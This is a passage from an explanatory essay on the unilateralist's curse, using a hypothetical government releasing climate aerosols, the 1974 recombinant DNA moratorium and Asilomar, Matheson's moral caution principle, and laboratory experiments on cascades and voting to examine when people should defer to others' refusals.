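**Private cost.** The whole world would share the benefit of a good release, but the government that carried it out would pay for the aircraft and face the lawsuits. Such costs can deter people even when nobody doubts that an action is good. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave all but one member of each small group a $10 bonus. Any member with a bonus could give up a fixed sum so that the one without would receive $10 minus that sum. When only one person could help and choices were anonymous, 21% refused when helping cost $1 and 40% when it cost $4. Part of the increase may reflect the smaller gift, since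 the recipient got $9 at the lower cost and $6 at the higher, but the help was plainly worth having in both cases.

Self-interest can distort a judgement as well as a decision. Goldman cites research finding that, among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. If the governments that declined all took advice from people with something to lose from a release, she should discount their stated reasons too. A government that declined even though it would have profited from the release probably had strong evidence against it, so she should give its refusal extra weight.

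A country that lacks the aircraft to carry out a plan has not refused to do it, so its inaction is no evidence against the plan. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents are unable to act only because they once judged the idea bad and stopped developing the means, so a vote limited to those able to act leaves out many early opponents. A leader who counts refusals can make the same mistake. If ten countries studied the idea and closed their programmes because they expected harm, she should count ten refusals, though with less weight if they decided before important evidence came in.

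**The others may never have considered it.** Inaction looks the same whether a government debated the release for a year or never put it on an agenda. If the others never thought about it, the leader is in nearly the same position as someone who alone can act, and their inaction gives her no reason to doubt her estimate. This is most plausible for new or obscure ideas. It is much less likely that everyone overlooked a famous proposal that many capable people could have acted on for years.

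**Different values.** Some governments might oppose deliberately altering the climate on principle. They would decline however well the release was likely to work, so their refusals are no evidence about its effects. Others might care about the same effects but weigh them differently. A government that counts a unit of harm as heavily as nineteen units of benefit needs to be 95% confident before acting, so its refusal, like that of any peer with a high threshold, is weak evidence. The leader may still want to consider whether such governments are right about what matters, but that is a question about her values, which she can't resolve with more climate data.

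### Waiting, and leaving it to somebody else

A government that declines to act may only be waiting. Suppose a government has the same stakes as the leader, a gain of 1 if the release is good and a loss of 4 if it is bad, and is 90% confident that it would be good. Acting now has an expected value of 0.5. But if a small trial will show for certain within a year whether a release would be good, and the delay will reduce the benefit by a tenth, then waiting and acting only on a good result has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The government should wait, even though its confidence is above the 80% at which it would ordinarily act.

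Acting at once is better only if 5*p* − 4 is greater than 0.9*p*, which requires about 97.6% confidence. So a refusal while the trial is running shows only that a government is less than 97.6% sure. By the same calculation as for other high thresholds, each refusal multiplies the odds by about 0.95, and nineteen of them lower the leader's confidence from 90% to 78%. They are also a reminder that she could wait for the trial herself.

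Waiting is less useful if everyone is waiting for everyone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that when people can choose when to decide, each has an incentive to delay in the hope of learning from whoever goes first. They expect the best-informed person to go first, because she has the least to gain by waiting. In a unilateralist situation, however, nobody can watch a full release before deciding whether to have one. Governments can learn from each other only through trials, studies and stated opinions. If each holds these back until the others speak, they may all stay silent for a long time without any of them having judged against the action.

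People also decline because they expect someone else to act. Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal and wonders whether to report it. One call is enough, and hundreds of other drivers could make it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people can accept a loss *c* to give everyone, including herself, a benefit *b*, and one volunteer is enough.

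In the symmetric equilibrium, each person volunteers with the same probability *x*. Volunteering is worth *b* − *c* to her, while holding back is worth *b* unless all the others hold back too. She will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equally good, which requires (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. It follows that

probability that nobody acts = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

In the volunteer's dilemma, if the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 4% in a group of two, 13% in a group of five and 18% in a group of twenty. Each person in the group of twenty volunteers only 8% of the time, even though they all know that the action is good and would be worth doing alone. A larger group therefore makes inaction more likely, whereas in the unilateralist's curse it makes action more likely. One person's action is enough in both situations, but in the volunteer's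 dilemma that person bears the cost herself.

Bergstrom and colleagues found something similar when helping was anonymous and cost $4. Forty percent of people refused when they were the only possible helper, and 51% to 61% never offered when there were two to seven possible helpers. A related pattern is the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A bystander who takes the others' inaction as evidence that nothing is wrong may be mistaken, because they may only be waiting for her to act.

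This explanation is limited because some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues classed between 15% and 36% of their subjects as people who would rather do the good deed themselves than have someone else do it, depending on the cost and on whether helpers received public recognition. If 15% of those able to act are like this, a group of nineteen has about a 5% chance of containing none. When an action requires little sacrifice, is widely known and is likely to earn credit for whoever takes it, the leader can't easily explain nineteen refusals by assuming each left it to the others. However, laboratory experiments with small sums are a poor guide to how many governments would be this eager to act.

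### Finding out why they declined

The leader who wants to act will find it easy to believe that the others were copying, afraid or inattentive, so she should look for evidence of this before discounting their refusals. She should also ask the same questions about her supporters, who may all have read the same study or stand to gain from the release. If the refusals turn out to carry no information, that removes a reason to doubt her own estimate but doesn't justify raising it.

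People can often explain why they declined even when they cannot share their evidence. Most will have had more than one reason, and some will give the most respectable one, so records made at the time are better than later explanations.

| Reason for the refusal | Weight as evidence against the action | A question that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgement on the merits | Full weight for each refusal | What did you conclude before you heard from the others? |
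| Reliance on a shared study or model | About one refusal in all if the shared source settled the matter | Which data and models did you use? |
| Copying earlier refusals | Little beyond the first one or two | What would you have done if you had gone first? |
| Following another government after checking its reasons | Can match or exceed an independent refusal | What did you check, and what result would have changed your mind? |
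| A high standard of proof, or an allowance already made for the curse | Weak for each refusal, though many can still add up | How likely do you think it is that the action would be good, on your own evidence? |
| Private cost or liability | None if cost alone decided it | Would you favour the action if someone else paid and took the blame? |
| Inability | None, unless they gave up the means because they expected harm | Did you ever consider acquiring the means, and why did you stop? |
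| Never having considered it | None | When did you discuss it, and who examined it? |
| Different values | Little or none about the action's effects | What do you think would happen, whether or not you would welcome it? |
| Waiting for information | Weak, and only until the information arrives | What are you waiting to learn, and when do you expect to know? |
| Expecting someone else to act | None | Would you act if you knew that nobody else would? |

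## Yielding in action while keeping one's belief

Suppose the leader has questioned the nineteen governments and found that most were copying, waiting or worried about the cost. She is still 90% confident that the release would be good, above her 80% threshold. Even so, Bostrom and colleagues think she may have reason to "comply in action, defy in thought", leaving the decision to the group or to someone acting for it. They propose this for cases where people cannot resolve their disagreement by sharing evidence or adjusting their beliefs.

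### Why someone unmoved by the group might comply

A rule that restrains the leader also restrains everyone else, and she can value that even if she has no doubts about herself. Suppose she never misjudges an action, but four other governments make estimates with a typical error of 1. If all five act on their own estimates, at least one of the four will take an action worth −1 about half the time, and she cannot stop it. If the five hold a majority vote, they take that action only 1.4% of the time. She should clearly prefer the vote, even though it also rejects an action worth +1, which she would always have taken, 1.4% of the time.

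She would do better still if the others obeyed the vote and she did not. But every leader who trusts her own judgement could claim the same exemption, and if they all did, the vote would restrain nobody. So the argument works only for someone willing to follow the rule she wants others to follow.

Some moral theories make that willingness a duty. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Bostrom and colleagues think those rules would probably include one against acting alone, because few people can work out the right amount of caution for themselves. People with other moral views can treat the rule as a guide to doing what they already have reason to do. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's defence of legal authority. Raz argued that a person should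 normally accept an authority if following its directives would help her act on her own reasons better than weighing them herself would.

### Handing over the decision

Under the simplest norm that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, the tallest person able to act makes the decision. She acts if she thinks the action is good, and everyone else holds back. When anyone may act, the most optimistic person decides, which biases the group towards action. The norm removes this bias because height has nothing to do with optimism, so the group makes errors as often as one person deciding alone.

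If the tallest person decides, nobody has to discuss the merits, but each person must know whether somebody taller could act. Anyone unaware of the others will go ahead. The norm also offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues think people would be very unlikely to accept it. A group could choose its best-informed member instead, but it would first have to agree on who that was.

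People may find it easier to defer to existing laws and customs. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this where the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did so. Their example is a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information, after two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons. The agreement had no legal force, but it meant that one editor's approval was no longer enough to publish such a paper in those journals.

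This norm fails where no institution covers everyone who can act. If each of the twenty governments obeys its own national law on aerosols, the country with the most permissive law decides for the world. An institution may also be biased, and people who defer to it will repeat its mistakes.

Where no suitable institution exists, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people promote a majority vote among those able to act, obey the result and encourage others to do the same. If each person votes for the action whenever she estimates its value to be positive, the result depends on the median estimate, so one extreme estimate cannot decide it. Voting is also familiar, which makes people more likely to accept the outcome. But the voters must be able to find each other, communicate and trust one another to comply.

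A vote also doesn't measure how good or bad each voter thinks the action is. If two governments put its value at +0.2 and a third at −3, the action wins by two votes to one, although the average estimate is about −0.9. Voters may also rely on the same source, so a large majority may reflect only one judgement.

People who cannot communicate can imagine the vote instead. Under this norm, someone acts only if she thinks most of those able to act would vote in favour. Bostrom and colleagues say this removes the bias if everyone predicts the others' views accurately. They say it still helps somewhat if people overestimate how many agree with them, provided that the most optimistic realise they are unusually optimistic.

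That proviso matters. In the model where good and bad actions are equally common, someone who knows only her own positive estimate should expect the action to be good, and therefore expect most of the others to have positive estimates too. She will imagine winning the vote and act as she would have without the norm. Imagining a vote restrains her only if she knows something more, such as how these peers judged similar proposals or that all of them could have acted and have not.

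Bostrom and colleagues expect the best norm to combine several of these, depending on which laws exist and how easily people can communicate. They do not claim their list is complete.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he paused because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

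Berg's restraint did not stop anyone else. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had inserted a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Several scientists then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate. In *Session I Keynote*, Baltimore (2022) recalls that the Academy was slow to respond, so Berg telephoned a few people and formed a committee, which wrote its statement in a day of meetings.

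In July 1974, the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year.

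Berg and colleagues admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or perhaps abandoned. A scientist could therefore think the danger was imaginary and still comply. Many protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. Time's *Doomsday* found no similar attempt at self-restraint since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

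About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health issued the guidelines in July 1976. Each type of experiment was matched to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could propose changes as they gained experience, and within a few years they found that the dangers were minimal.

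Several conditions made compliance easier. The pause covered only certain experiments, and scientists could expect a meeting within months to reconsider it. The National Institutes of Health funded most of the work, so once the guidelines were in place, it could enforce them by withholding money. The organisers also limited what the meeting discussed. One of the four non-scientists who took part later brought many of the meeting's leaders back to Asilomar. His article *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) reports their consensus that the meeting had succeeded only because of those limits.

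James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter proposing the moratorium but soon turned against regulation. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were the only two at the meeting to warn that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory. Distillations magazine quotes him as later calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Because Watson had helped propose the moratorium, the scientists who protested but still complied are better examples of people who yielded in action while keeping their beliefs.

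The episode is good evidence that a scientific community can hold back together while its members disagree. It is much weaker evidence that the pause prevented harm, because the experiments turned out to be safer than the committee feared. That does not make the pause a mistake, since nobody knew this in 1974 and the pause was partly meant to give scientists time to find out.

### Who should have a vote

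The scientists at Asilomar largely decided for themselves how to restrict their own work. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that public interest groups took no part, although an escaped organism could have harmed anyone. Legislators and activists soon joined the dispute. Berg himself doubted in 2008 that such a meeting could work again. He thought views had become more contentious, and he expected a conference seeking consensus to end in acrimony and stalemate.

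Bostrom and colleagues consider three possible electorates, and do not choose between them:

- Those able to act are often the easiest to identify, and their compliance is what lifts the curse. But they may be few and unrepresentative, partly because people who judged the action harmful may have given up the means to do it.
- Those competent to judge have the most relevant evidence. Somebody has to decide who they are, however, and a leader who wants to act can easily find reasons to exclude the experts who disagree with her.
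- Those affected have the strongest moral claim. If two of the three people able to act are in favour, and almost all of the millions who would bear the consequences are against, it seems wrong to count only the three. But millions of people may know little about the subject, and some of those affected may not have been born.

The choice can reverse the result, as it might have for Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. One response is to have experts estimate how likely the aerosols are to do harm and have representatives of those affected decide how much risk is acceptable. This would not settle every case, because people also disagree about which effects count as harms, but it would give each group the part of the decision it has the best claim to make.

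Secret information makes a wide vote harder. Suppose a few HIV researchers discover how to make the virus spread through the air and are considering whether to publish. They cannot ask the public without revealing the discovery. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the researchers imagine a world where the public already knows about it, and ask whether most people there would vote to publish it in the actual world. The researchers would still be guessing, and those who want to publish may imagine a public that agrees with them.

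Bostrom and colleagues also consider a party that will not accept the result of a vote. In their example, five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to be bound by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. Letting the fifth vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own. Excluding it for refusing to comply also gives other nations more reason to comply.

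The group loses little here by excluding the fifth nation's vote. A vote in favour cannot affect whether the project goes ahead, and could only give the project a majority it might otherwise lack. The other four can still listen to the fifth nation's evidence.

It is still worthwhile for four nations to comply even if they cannot restrain the fifth. In the estimate model, five nations that all act on their own estimates will take an action worth −1 about 58% of the time. If four of them follow a majority vote and the fifth acts whenever its own estimate is positive, that falls to about 17%. If all five comply, it falls to 3%, so the single defector accounts for most of the risk that remains when four comply.

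### When to wait although one's belief favours acting

Someone can comply by postponing the action rather than giving it up for good. The 1974 letter asked for a pause, and the benefits of a pause can far outweigh its drawbacks, even for someone whose own belief favours acting now.

Suppose a leader is 70% confident in an action that gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. Her threshold is two thirds, so she is just confident enough to act, and acting now is worth

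0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10.

She could instead wait for the opinion of an independent adviser who judges both good and bad actions correctly 80% of the time, and act only if the adviser approves. The chance that the action is good and the adviser approves is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. The chance that it is bad and the adviser approves is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. Before any cost of delay, waiting is therefore worth

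0.56 × 1 − 0.06 × 2 = 0.44.

The adviser's approval would raise her confidence to 90%, while disapproval would lower it to 37% and stop her. Waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.34, which is more than three times the value of acting now.

An emergency can make acting now better than waiting. Suppose aerosols would prevent a famine only if governments released them this month, and the adviser will reply after that. Waiting is then worth 0, while acting now is still worth 0.10. If delay only reduces the benefit, waiting remains better until about 61% of the benefit is gone. A leader who believes she faces an emergency should therefore ask how much of the benefit would be lost by waiting, and whether the governments that declined see the same deadline.

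Waiting is valuable in this example because the harm is large and permanent. If the leader could stop a bad release early and limit the loss to 0.5, her threshold would fall to one third. She would then act even if the adviser disapproved, because she would still be 37% confident. She would gain nothing by waiting for the adviser's opinion, since it could not change her decision.

Noisy judgement also favours waiting, especially when people underestimate the noise. Suppose only 60% of the actions in which the leader feels 70% confident turn out well. Acting now would then lose 0.20 on average, whereas waiting for the adviser would still gain 0.32. But if her 70% already allows for her errors, she should not reduce it again for them.

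When many people are able to act, she needs more confidence to act before she has heard from the others. Waiting is also safer, because if the action later proves to be good, many others can still take it.

### The argument from moral caution

These calculations weigh harm against benefits. In *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Matheson (2016) argues that taking some risks is itself morally wrong. On his principle, a person should not do something if she ought to believe that it is a serious moral wrong, or to suspend judgement on whether it is, and she knows that refraining would not be wrong.

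Matheson's later paper, *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, illustrates this with Vlad, who is crushing old cars at a junkyard. His friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car, but another friend is quite sure that she hasn't. Vlad doesn't know who is right, but he knows that there is nothing wrong with waiting. It would be wrong for him to crush the car before finding out, even if it turned out to be empty.

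Disagreement can put someone in Vlad's position. Matheson argues that when experts are widely divided on a moral question, people should suspend judgement about it, even if they already have an opinion. The principle depends on what a person would be justified in believing, so it can apply to a leader who defies in thought by keeping her belief anyway. But if the evidence justifies her confidence despite the disagreement, as some steadfast philosophers might say, the principle does not restrain her.

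It also applies less often than it first seems. Matheson thinks it forbids eating animals for pleasure, because experts disagree about whether that is wrong but nearly all accept that abstaining is permissible. It doesn't settle whether to use animals in cancer research, because many people think it would be seriously wrong to give up research that might save human lives. Whether it forbids releasing aerosols depends on how much good the release would do. If the benefits are modest, holding back is plainly permissible, and a leader who should be unsure whether the release would be a serious wrong must not go ahead. If warming is killing large numbers of people, holding back is also morally disputed, and she must decide on other grounds.

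The risk must also be considerable. Matheson contrasts his principle with a stricter one that requires a person always to choose the option most likely to be permissible. He thinks an action that is 89% likely to be permissible is not risky enough for his own principle to forbid.

Critics could object that moral caution gives too much power to people who are badly wrong. Matheson considers a society whose best-informed moral thinkers are divided over whether interracial marriage is a serious wrong. Staying single is plainly permissible there, so his principle seems to forbid a couple to marry. He offers three replies:

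- If moral progress depends on someone defying the accepted view, and she has good reason to think so, she may not know that holding back is permissible. The principle then does not apply to her.
- One could accept the verdict. Living among people who are confused about morality may really leave a person with fewer permissible choices, just as Vlad had fewer until he knew whether the car was empty.
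- One could weaken the principle so that it applies only when holding back has no significant moral cost to the person. Giving up a marriage is such a cost, so the couple may marry.

The weaker version is the most convincing, since it is hard to believe that other people's confusion could make it wrong for the couple to marry. But it is less useful to anyone deciding whether to act alone, because a leader who thinks the aerosols would save lives could say that holding back has a significant moral downside, and the dispute would then be about whether she is right.

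### Whether yielding surrenders responsibility

Someone who complies against her own judgement may seem to be letting other people make her moral judgements. Philosophers have a related worry about moral deference, adopting a moral belief simply because somebody else holds it. Someone who defers may not understand why the belief is true, and so cannot act for the reasons that make it true. Matheson replies that moral caution does not require deference. Disagreement may remove a cautious person's justification for a belief without giving her a new one, and she can understand for herself why going ahead would be reckless.

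A leader who accepts a vote can give the same reply. She has not adopted the majority's opinion, and the decision to comply is her own. She has to be able to defend the procedure, and saying that the others voted for it is a poor defence if she never asked whether the vote was a sensible way to decide. She should oppose the procedure if she finds that the voters were frightened, bribed or badly informed.

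Matheson discusses a different objection from Weatherson, who argues that people who avoid an action merely because it might be wrong care about morality in the abstract and not about what makes actions right or wrong. A good person saves a drowning child because the child matters, not because saving children is the right thing to do. Matheson answers that if recklessness is part of what makes an action wrong, someone who avoids being reckless is responding to the right reason. The leader can also say that she is holding back because of the people the aerosols might harm.

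None of these replies removes the loss from complying when the group is wrong. If the leader holds back a release that would have saved a million lives, those people die even though she respected the procedure. She can fairly say that the same rule prevents harmful releases she could not have stopped. That justifies following the rule in general, but it is less persuasive as the stakes rise and as her evidence that the group has made a specific mistake gets stronger.

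### What the principle requires of a lone objector

Moral caution can only forbid actions, never permit one that would otherwise be wrong. The principle of conformity goes further because it also covers spoiling, where one person can block what everybody else wants. In such cases, a lone objector is usually expected to go along.

The same reasoning applies when any one party can block an action. Suppose a treaty needs all twenty states to ratify it. If each state blocks it whenever its own estimate is negative, many good treaties will fail. A state's objection is decisive only if the other nineteen are in favour, so before blocking the treaty it should ask how likely the treaty is to be harmful given that all the others support it. In the estimate model, it should block only if its own evidence makes it about 90% confident that the treaty is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues note that their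 norms have similar versions for these cases. For example, the tallest person could decide whether to block, or an objector could block only if she thought most of the others would vote to block.

Suppose the objecting state thinks there is a 30% chance that the treaty is good, and a bad treaty would do twice as much harm as a good one would do good. The state should go along only if the chance that the treaty is good is above two thirds. If the nineteen other states judged independently and each is right 60% of the time, their support raises that chance to 99.9%, and the state should ratify. If all nineteen relied on one study that is also right 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 39%, and the state, judging by its own belief, should block the treaty.

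If the twenty states had agreed beforehand to follow the majority, the norm of deferring to a vote would still require the objector to ratify. Complying is hardest to defend in this case. The leader who holds back from releasing aerosols leaves the world as it was and can usually try again later, whereas the objector who ratifies takes part in something she thinks is more likely to do harm than good, and which may be impossible to undo. The case for complying is stronger if the treaty allows states to withdraw, or if the agreement to follow the majority has already prevented many worse vetoes.

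Some groups require unanimity on purpose because they think a harmful action would be much worse than a missed opportunity. A member of such a group who blocks a proposal on strong evidence is using the rule as intended. The principle is meant to prevent only the excess vetoes that occur when each member ignores what the others' support implies.

An objector who goes along can still publish her reasons, ask for a trial or a delay, and propose a date for reviewing the decision. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can abstain, which lets a resolution pass without its support. Watson and Lederberg argued against regulation at Asilomar, but the meeting did not require unanimity. If it had, either of them could have blocked any guidelines.

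## How people decide in experiments

When more people are able to act, a careful agent demands stronger evidence before acting alone. She also becomes less confident when she sees the others decline. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do either of these things.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied the unilateralist's curse directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. The people able to act shared the same goal and differed only in what they knew, so selfishness cannot easily explain the results.

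People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than holding back, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. The dislike of sole responsibility made a difference mainly when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

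The paper's abstract describes these patterns but gives no rates, so it does not show how large the errors were or whether judges did better than doctors. Lewis (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in his curriculum vitae, and NYU Stern's *Faculty Research*, which lists his department's publications into 2026, does not include it.

### A game with two boxes

The fifth experiment is simple enough to compare with the best possible play, and Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, rebuilt it as a computer simulation. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. If any player chooses B, the group must open B; otherwise it opens A. Each player privately receives a signal pointing to one box and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the signal is right. She decides in advance how strong a signal for B she would need to choose it.

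A player on her own should choose B whenever her signal favours it. In a group, she should consider the decisive case, where the others' restraint is evidence that the prize is in A. If they all require a signal of strength *t*, each one's restraint has a likelihood ratio of *t*/(2 − *t*), as for any peer with that threshold. The best shared threshold for *n* players is the one at which this evidence exactly cancels a signal of strength *t*:

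*t*/(1 − *t*) × (*t*/(2 − *t*))ⁿ⁻¹ = 1.

For two players, *t* is two thirds. The table compares the best threshold for larger groups with the typical thresholds in Baldava's simulation, which he fitted to the experiment's data. The last two columns show how often the group would open B when the prize is in A. The first of these is for groups in which every player uses the typical threshold for a one-cent prize.

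| Players | Typical threshold, one-cent prize | Typical threshold, one-dollar prize | Best threshold | Wrongly open B, typical players | Wrongly open B, best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 74% | 17% | 19% |
| 5 | 76% | 80% | 82% | 26% | 16% |
| 20 | 76% | 81% | 93% | 69% | 9% |
| 40 | 77% | 81% | 96% | 89% | 6% |

The typical player is cautious. She wants to be about 76% sure before she acts, while a player who ignored the others entirely would act at 51%. Her threshold is almost exactly right for a group of three, but it rises by only about one percentage point between a group of three and a group of forty, when it should rise by more than twenty.

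These figures come from one modeller's approximation to the data, so they are less reliable than the original results. He also found that players varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. This variation makes large groups do worse than the table suggests, because the least cautious players decide for everyone. With twenty players and a one-cent prize, allowing for it raises the estimated chance of wrongly opening B from 69% to about 78%.

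### Avoiding sole responsibility

The larger prize made players more cautious, by about four percentage points in Baldava's fit. The size of the prize should not affect the threshold, because it changes the value of being right about A and about B equally. Players may have feared being responsible for a costly mistake, or they may have thought harder when a dollar was at stake.

The extra caution helps only in some groups. With twenty players, it lowers the chance of wrongly opening B from 69% to about 53%, which is still far too high. With three, players are too cautious: they wrongly open B only 11% of the time but leave the prize in B 27% of the time, whereas the best threshold would give error rates of 19% and 17%, respectively.

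Lewis and colleagues found that this aversion matters most in small groups, which makes sense because blame is easier to share in large ones. Suppose a player opens B and finds it empty. If everyone uses the typical threshold for a one-cent prize, the chance that nobody else chose B is 89% in a group of three but only 33% in a group of twenty. The fear of sole blame therefore probably fades as the group grows, even though larger groups call for more caution.

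Agreeing with others also protects people who turn out to be wrong. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of a doctor who documents that her colleagues confirmed a diagnosis, which helps her defend herself against malpractice charges and her own regret. It also mentions intelligence analysts who believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and whose strongest excuse is still that the agencies agreed.

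When nineteen governments decline to release aerosols, each has the same protection from blame. If the release would have saved lives, no single government is to blame for the lost opportunity, while a government that acts alone and does harm bears all the blame. Some of the nineteen may therefore have declined a release they thought would probably do good, and the leader should check whether she is holding back for the same reason.

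Caviola, one of the researchers, lists the paper under the subtitle "Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning". That fits the first tendency better than the second, because someone who avoids blame may understand the situation perfectly and care about what will happen to her. Teaching her about the curse would not remove that motive, and if she stopped worrying about blame without learning about the curse, she could act alone more often.

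### Imagining the decisive case

Experiments on juries show more directly whether people consider when their own choice will matter. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), groups of three or six people voted on which of two jars was in use. Each person saw one ball, which matched the jar 70% of the time. Under the unanimity rule, a single vote to acquit blocks conviction, so voting to acquit corresponds to acting alone.

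In equilibrium, someone whose ball suggests innocence should vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. Voting to convict here is the equivalent of holding back. The actual rates were 36% and 48%, so people became more cautious in the larger group, but much less so than they would in equilibrium.

If we apply the observed rates to acting alone and assume that nobody acts on an unfavourable signal, a group of three would take a bad action 47% of the time, compared with 50% in equilibrium. A group of six would take one 64% of the time, compared with 48% in equilibrium. As in the game with boxes, groups of three are about as cautious as they should be, while larger groups are not cautious enough.

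We cannot tell from the averages how the jurors reasoned. Because the equilibrium involves randomising, no single vote shows whether a juror understood her position. A group in which some members reason perfectly and others always follow their own ball could produce much the same average as a group in which everyone half understands the problem.

In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) designed a voting experiment that separates these possibilities. Each subject voted alongside computers that followed known rules, so there was a right answer. In one version, she voted without seeing the computers' votes and had to work out how they must have voted if her own vote was to decide the result. In the other, she saw their votes before casting hers.

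Between 50% and 80% of subjects, depending on how much feedback they received, failed to choose optimally when they had to imagine the other votes. Experience and hints did not eliminate the problem. The subjects could draw the right conclusion from votes they had seen, so their difficulty was in reasoning from an event that might not have happened.

This is a problem for the principle of conformity, which is most demanding for people who do not yet know what the others have decided. A leader who learns that nineteen governments have declined will probably see that this counts against the release. If she has heard nothing, she may never think to ask what it would mean if she were the only one willing to act. She could make the question easier by imagining that the other nineteen had already refused and asking whether she would still go ahead, although hints failed in the laboratory, which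 suggests that this will not help everyone.

### Following others once their choices are visible

Seeing other people's choices helps, but people may still give them too little weight. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Six people guessed in turn which of two urns was in use. Each privately saw one ball, which indicated the correct urn two times in three, and heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the others' balls. If the first two guesses matched, the third person should follow them whatever her own ball showed.

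Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which earlier guesses made one possible. On its own, this suggests that people learn from others fairly well and sometimes follow them into a shared mistake, as the theory predicts.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled thirteen experiments of this type, with less favourable results. When people would, on average, have earned more by going against their own signal, they earned only 53% of what they could have, barely more than if they had chosen at random. The average person went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, though she should have done so as soon as they passed even odds.

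Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' accuracy from the data, although the experimenters had fixed it in advance. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures, they found that people learned from others considerably better than Weizsäcker had reported. The evidence that people favour their own signal is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they favour it.

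Suppose the leader overrates her own estimate as much as Weizsäcker found, treating the odds as twice as good as they are. She starts at 90% and needs odds of 4 to 1 to act, and each government that independently refuses is right 60% of the time. After three refusals the true odds are about 2.7 to 1, so she should hold back, but she sees them as 5.3 to 1 and goes ahead. A fourth refusal would stop her. If all nineteen had declined independently, she would hold back with or without a bias of this size.

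A dissenter could do far more damage by neglecting refusals she has to imagine than by underweighting those she knows about. In the game with boxes, a group of twenty typical players wrongly opens B more than seven times as often as it should. So a dissenter who can safely find out what the others have decided should do so, even if she expects to give their answers too little weight.

### Stubborn people in a cascade

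People who trust their own signals too much also change what later observers can learn. In the earlier example of governments deciding in turn, twenty refusals left a 19% chance that the action was good, because every government after the second declined whatever its signal. Suppose instead that 30% of the time, each later government with a favourable signal ignores the earlier refusals and acts. Each later refusal is then some evidence of an unfavourable signal, and after twenty refusals the chance that the action is good is about 1%.

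A long run of refusals among real people is therefore likely to be stronger evidence than cascade theory implies, as long as those who refused later had evidence of their own and might have acted on it. The leader cannot dismiss nineteen refusals as copying just because each government knew about the earlier ones.

But the same stubbornness makes a long run of refusals less likely when the action is bad. Twenty governments that follow the cascade perfectly take a bad action 34% of the time. If each government after the second acts on a favourable signal 30% of the time, that figure rises to 84%. Letting everyone see the earlier refusals will not remove the curse if enough of them are willing to overrule those refusals.

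### From games to real disputes

Unlike the leader, players in these experiments know how many others can act, how reliable each signal is, and that the signals are independent. If people fail to adjust for group size when the number is printed on the screen, they are unlikely to do better when they have to guess it.

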